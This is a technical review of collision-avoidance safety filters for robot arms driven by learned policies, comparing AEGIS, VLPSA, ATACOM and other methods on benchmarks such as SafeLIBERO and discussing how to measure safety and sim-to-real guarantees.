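Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO because objects in the original LIBERO tasks rarely get in the arm's way. They took 16 tasks from four LIBERO suites and made two versions of each, one with obstacles near the target and one with obstacles across the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 episodes with randomized object positions, 1,600 in total. A collision doesn't end the episode.

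In Hu and colleagues' own tests, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. Success fell only on the suite of long tasks, from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the policy may then fail to resume the task.

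VLPSA protects the whole arm and any held object, and it uses a map of occupied space instead of the single ellipsoid. It solves Poisson's equation over the free space in that map. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive everywhere else, so it can replace the clearance in the barrier condition. Each update took 262 milliseconds with a grid of 1-centimeter cells over the whole workspace, and 8.5 milliseconds with 1-centimeter cells only around the task and 3-centimeter cells elsewhere.

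On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%. The same paper reran AEGIS under its own protocol and measured 73.0%. Subtracting the published rates from each other sorts the episodes into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Policy alone | AEGIS | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| Completed with a collision | 30.8% | 13.7% | 3.4% |
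| Not completed, no collision | 4.8% | 18.6% | 39.1% |
| Not completed, with a collision | 46.1% | 13.3% | 5.4% |

VLPSA had a third as many episodes with collisions as AEGIS but completed about the same share of tasks safely. In most of its extra collision-free episodes, the arm didn't finish the task. In some of these unfinished episodes, the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

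The policy alone scored 17.1% in one paper and 23.1% in the other because the papers count collisions differently. According to Agarwal, the benchmark's released code flags an episode if the protected object's displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 millimeter. Zhen and colleagues use a threshold of 1 centimeter. *Your Model Already Knows* counts contact with any obstacle other than the target. The VLPSA paper counts an episode only if the visible surfaces overlap or an obstacle moves without any recorded contact.

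*Your Model Already Knows* also adds a third level to SafeLIBERO, with obstacles that it describes as moving adversarially. Each obstacle moves in a straight line between two points for 1.5 seconds, at a speed chosen so that a competent filter should succeed, and then stops. This is a useful test of whether a filter updates obstacle positions quickly enough, but nobody searched for the most harmful movement.

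### The remaining 8.8%

If VLPSA's assumptions had held throughout, none of the 1,600 episodes should have contained a collision, but about 140 did. *VLPSA* attributes the collisions partly to obstacles the cameras never saw, even though the simulated readings had no noise. Held objects also sometimes slipped in the gripper, so they no longer occupied the space the filter was protecting.

The third cause is the simulator, which calculates contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface. When the arm touches one of these invisible extensions, the contact force makes it deviate from its commanded speed and can push it into the visible object. The paper already excludes contacts in which the visible surfaces stayed apart. Only 41% of VLPSA's recorded collisions remained after this exclusion, compared with 89% for the policy alone. If the same percentages apply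 to episodes, VLPSA's collision rate without the exclusion would have been about 21% instead of 8.8%.

None of these collisions contradicts the theorem, because its assumptions had failed in each case. But users can't work out from the theorem how often those assumptions will fail. The 8.8% was measured on randomly drawn scenes, so it has the same limits as any other rate measured that way. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the three causes, so it isn't clear how much improving the cameras would help.

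AEGIS leaves more collisions because its theorem guarantees only that the gripper won't hit the one obstacle the vision-language model picked. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to choosing the wrong obstacle, locating it inaccurately or discarding too many of its points, and note that the arm's unprotected links may also hit things.

When Zhen and colleagues protected the whole arm and any object it held, none of the 400 episodes in the suite that varies the target object were unsafe, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.75% on the rate of unsafe episodes. Like their other results, this excludes errors in identifying objects.

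The AEGIS and VLPSA papers also show the barrier value staying positive during a run. This confirms that the filter enforced its own condition, but it can't reveal an obstacle missing from the filter's map, because the value is computed from that map. On a real arm, a tester needs to measure clearance separately, with sensors that the filter doesn't use.

### Filters in crowded scenes

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang, 2026) compared several kinds of filter on a simulated humanoid robot whose arms had to reach goals among stationary obstacles. The table gives the number of control steps with a collision.

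| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

A potential field pushes the robot away from obstacles with an artificial force. The sliding-mode filter reacts when the robot nears the boundary, and the two safe-set methods choose actions that keep a safety score within limits. With 5 obstacles, four of the five methods had no collisions, so they would have seemed equally safe if that had been the only test. The barrier filter did best with 15 obstacles and the sliding-mode filter with 30.

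Sensor faults also changed the ranking of the filters. Collisions rose sharply for the potential field when the distance readings contained random noise, but it had the fewest collisions when the readings arrived late. These faults were random perturbations and preset delays, not the results of a search, despite the title. Ghosh and colleagues used only three random seeds in their baseline comparison because a single run could take hours, so the exact order of the filters might change with more seeds.

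Some runs repeatedly printed "No Solution", which suggests the filter couldn't find an action that satisfied all its constraints. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, so nobody can tell how many of the collisions it caused.

### Safe steps and safe trajectories

ATACOM, the filter that Tölle and colleagues added to $\pi_0$, builds the limits into the actions themselves. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by some of its developers, compares the method to moving on a sphere. A point that always moves along the surface, never inward or outward, stays on the sphere. To use this idea for a keep-out zone, ATACOM turns the inequality $c \ge 0$ into an equation by adding an extra variable that absorbs the spare clearance. The solutions of the equation form a surface, and the filter converts every action into a motion along it:

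$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}} + a_{\text{err}} + B\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

The matrix $B$ turns the policy's action into a motion along the surface. The first term compensates for changes in the constraint caused by the system's own motion, and the second returns the arm to the safe set if it has left.

The correction is necessary because a digital controller moves in short straight steps. On a sphere of 10 centimeters radius, a 1-centimeter step tangent to the surface ends half a millimeter outside it. Halving the step cuts the error to a quarter, but no step length makes it zero. Robohub accepts these small violations because real sensors and motors are imprecise anyway.

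In the real-robot tests by Tölle and colleagues, every run with ATACOM was safe. Success fell most clearly on the hardest task, and successful runs took an average of 25 seconds instead of 23. On the easiest task, the filter improved success because it kept the gripper from hitting the table and losing its alignment. ATACOM's safety guarantee requires a known formula for each constraint.

The ATACOM paper also notes that the method enforces constraints at each step but can't ensure safety over a whole trajectory if other agents act against the robot. It gives the example of a prey animal that avoids each predator at every moment while the predators gradually trap it.

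A safety filter can trap an arm even when every step follows the filter's rule. Suppose a hand pushes slowly toward the gripper, which has a shelf 20 centimeters behind it. At each step, the filter backs the gripper away because that action is safe. After 20 centimeters the gripper has nowhere left to go, although it could have escaped by moving sideways at the start.

To prevent this, a filter has to know which states still have a way out. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, calculates this with a value function. With $h(s)$ as the safety margin in state $s$ and $f(s,a)$ as the state that follows action $a$,

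$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\,h(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

If $V(s)$ is negative, the system will eventually fail whatever the controller does. If an opponent reacts to the arm, the formula must also assume the opponent's worst move after each action. The state with the gripper in front of the shelf would then have a low value long before the gripper ran out of room.

Computing $V$ exactly is practical only for systems with few variables and known dynamics. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* trains a neural network to approximate it from camera images and a written constraint. The filter accepts an action only if its estimated value exceeds a small positive margin, which allows for learning errors. Without a proven limit on those errors, the margin does not guarantee safety.

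### From a simulator to a real robot

A safety proof applies to hardware only if its assumptions hold there. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a system may keep its success rate on a real robot while its safety interventions start to come too late.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a favorable result for a wheeled robot driving indoors. Before the test, a verification program certified the robot's safety module for 77.1% of all possible inputs, and a shield handled the rest. On the real robot, the shield was active in 7.8% of steps. This figure can differ from the uncertified 22.9% because a robot doesn't encounter all inputs equally often. Moving the furniture could raise the 7.8% without changing the proof. The guarantee also depends on correctly calibrated safety sensors.

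*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the unsafe behavior that policies trained with domain randomization can still show on real robots. During training, it penalizes a policy for entering situations where the randomized simulators disagree. Its guarantee holds only for an assumed range of real conditions.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. Their method, Dejavu, decides whether a new policy may replace one that is already running safely. It uses only recordings of the old policy, so the new one takes no risks during the test. Each recorded cost at step $t$ gets the weight

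$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

which makes costs count more if they followed actions that the new policy would choose more often. The new policy goes into service only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below a fixed limit.

A developer who tests one update after another will eventually approve an unsafe one by chance. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed error probability among all future tests. In the simplest version, a total of 5% allows 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5%. The full method saves data by carrying the unused share over to later tests after a successful test.

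This result is weaker than a barrier proof in that it limits only an average cost, so it permits occasional violations. It also works best when the new policy is similar to the old one. If the new policy is 1% more likely to choose each recorded action, the weight after 400 steps is 54. At 10% it exceeds $10^{16}$, and a few recordings would determine the estimate. Dejavu limits the weights and encourages the new policy to stay close to the old one, but Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that cutting off large weights can make a policy look safer than it is.

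### What to count when a filter is running

With a filter in place, a low violation rate no longer shows that the policy itself is safe. A tester should also count the steps at which the filter changed the action and record the size of each change. A filter that intervenes in 2% of steps near the vase may only be reducing the speed slightly, but if it intervenes in 60%, the policy repeatedly outputs actions that would move the arm into the zone, and the arm's safety depends almost entirely on the filter.

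Stops should be counted separately and grouped by cause. An arm that stops because a hand is close is working as intended, but one that stops because the filter found no solution may be in the path of a moving obstacle.

Counting the tasks lost to a filter requires running the same scenes with and without it. On the SafeLIBERO suite that varies the target object, VLPSA reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%, but it mostly removed successes that involved a collision, which a safety-conscious user wouldn't want. Successes with a collision fell from 28.7% to 0.8%, while those without one rose from 20.8% to 38.2%.

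The violation rate of the unfiltered policy still matters, because it shows what could happen when the filter fails. Suppose the policy alone would enter the zone in 30% of episodes, and the filter loses track of the vase in 1%. If the two problems are independent, the combined system enters the zone in 0.3% of episodes. If glare on a shared camera causes both, the rate could be as high as 1%. Testers can check for such shared failures by disturbing the camera images while both the policy and the filter run.
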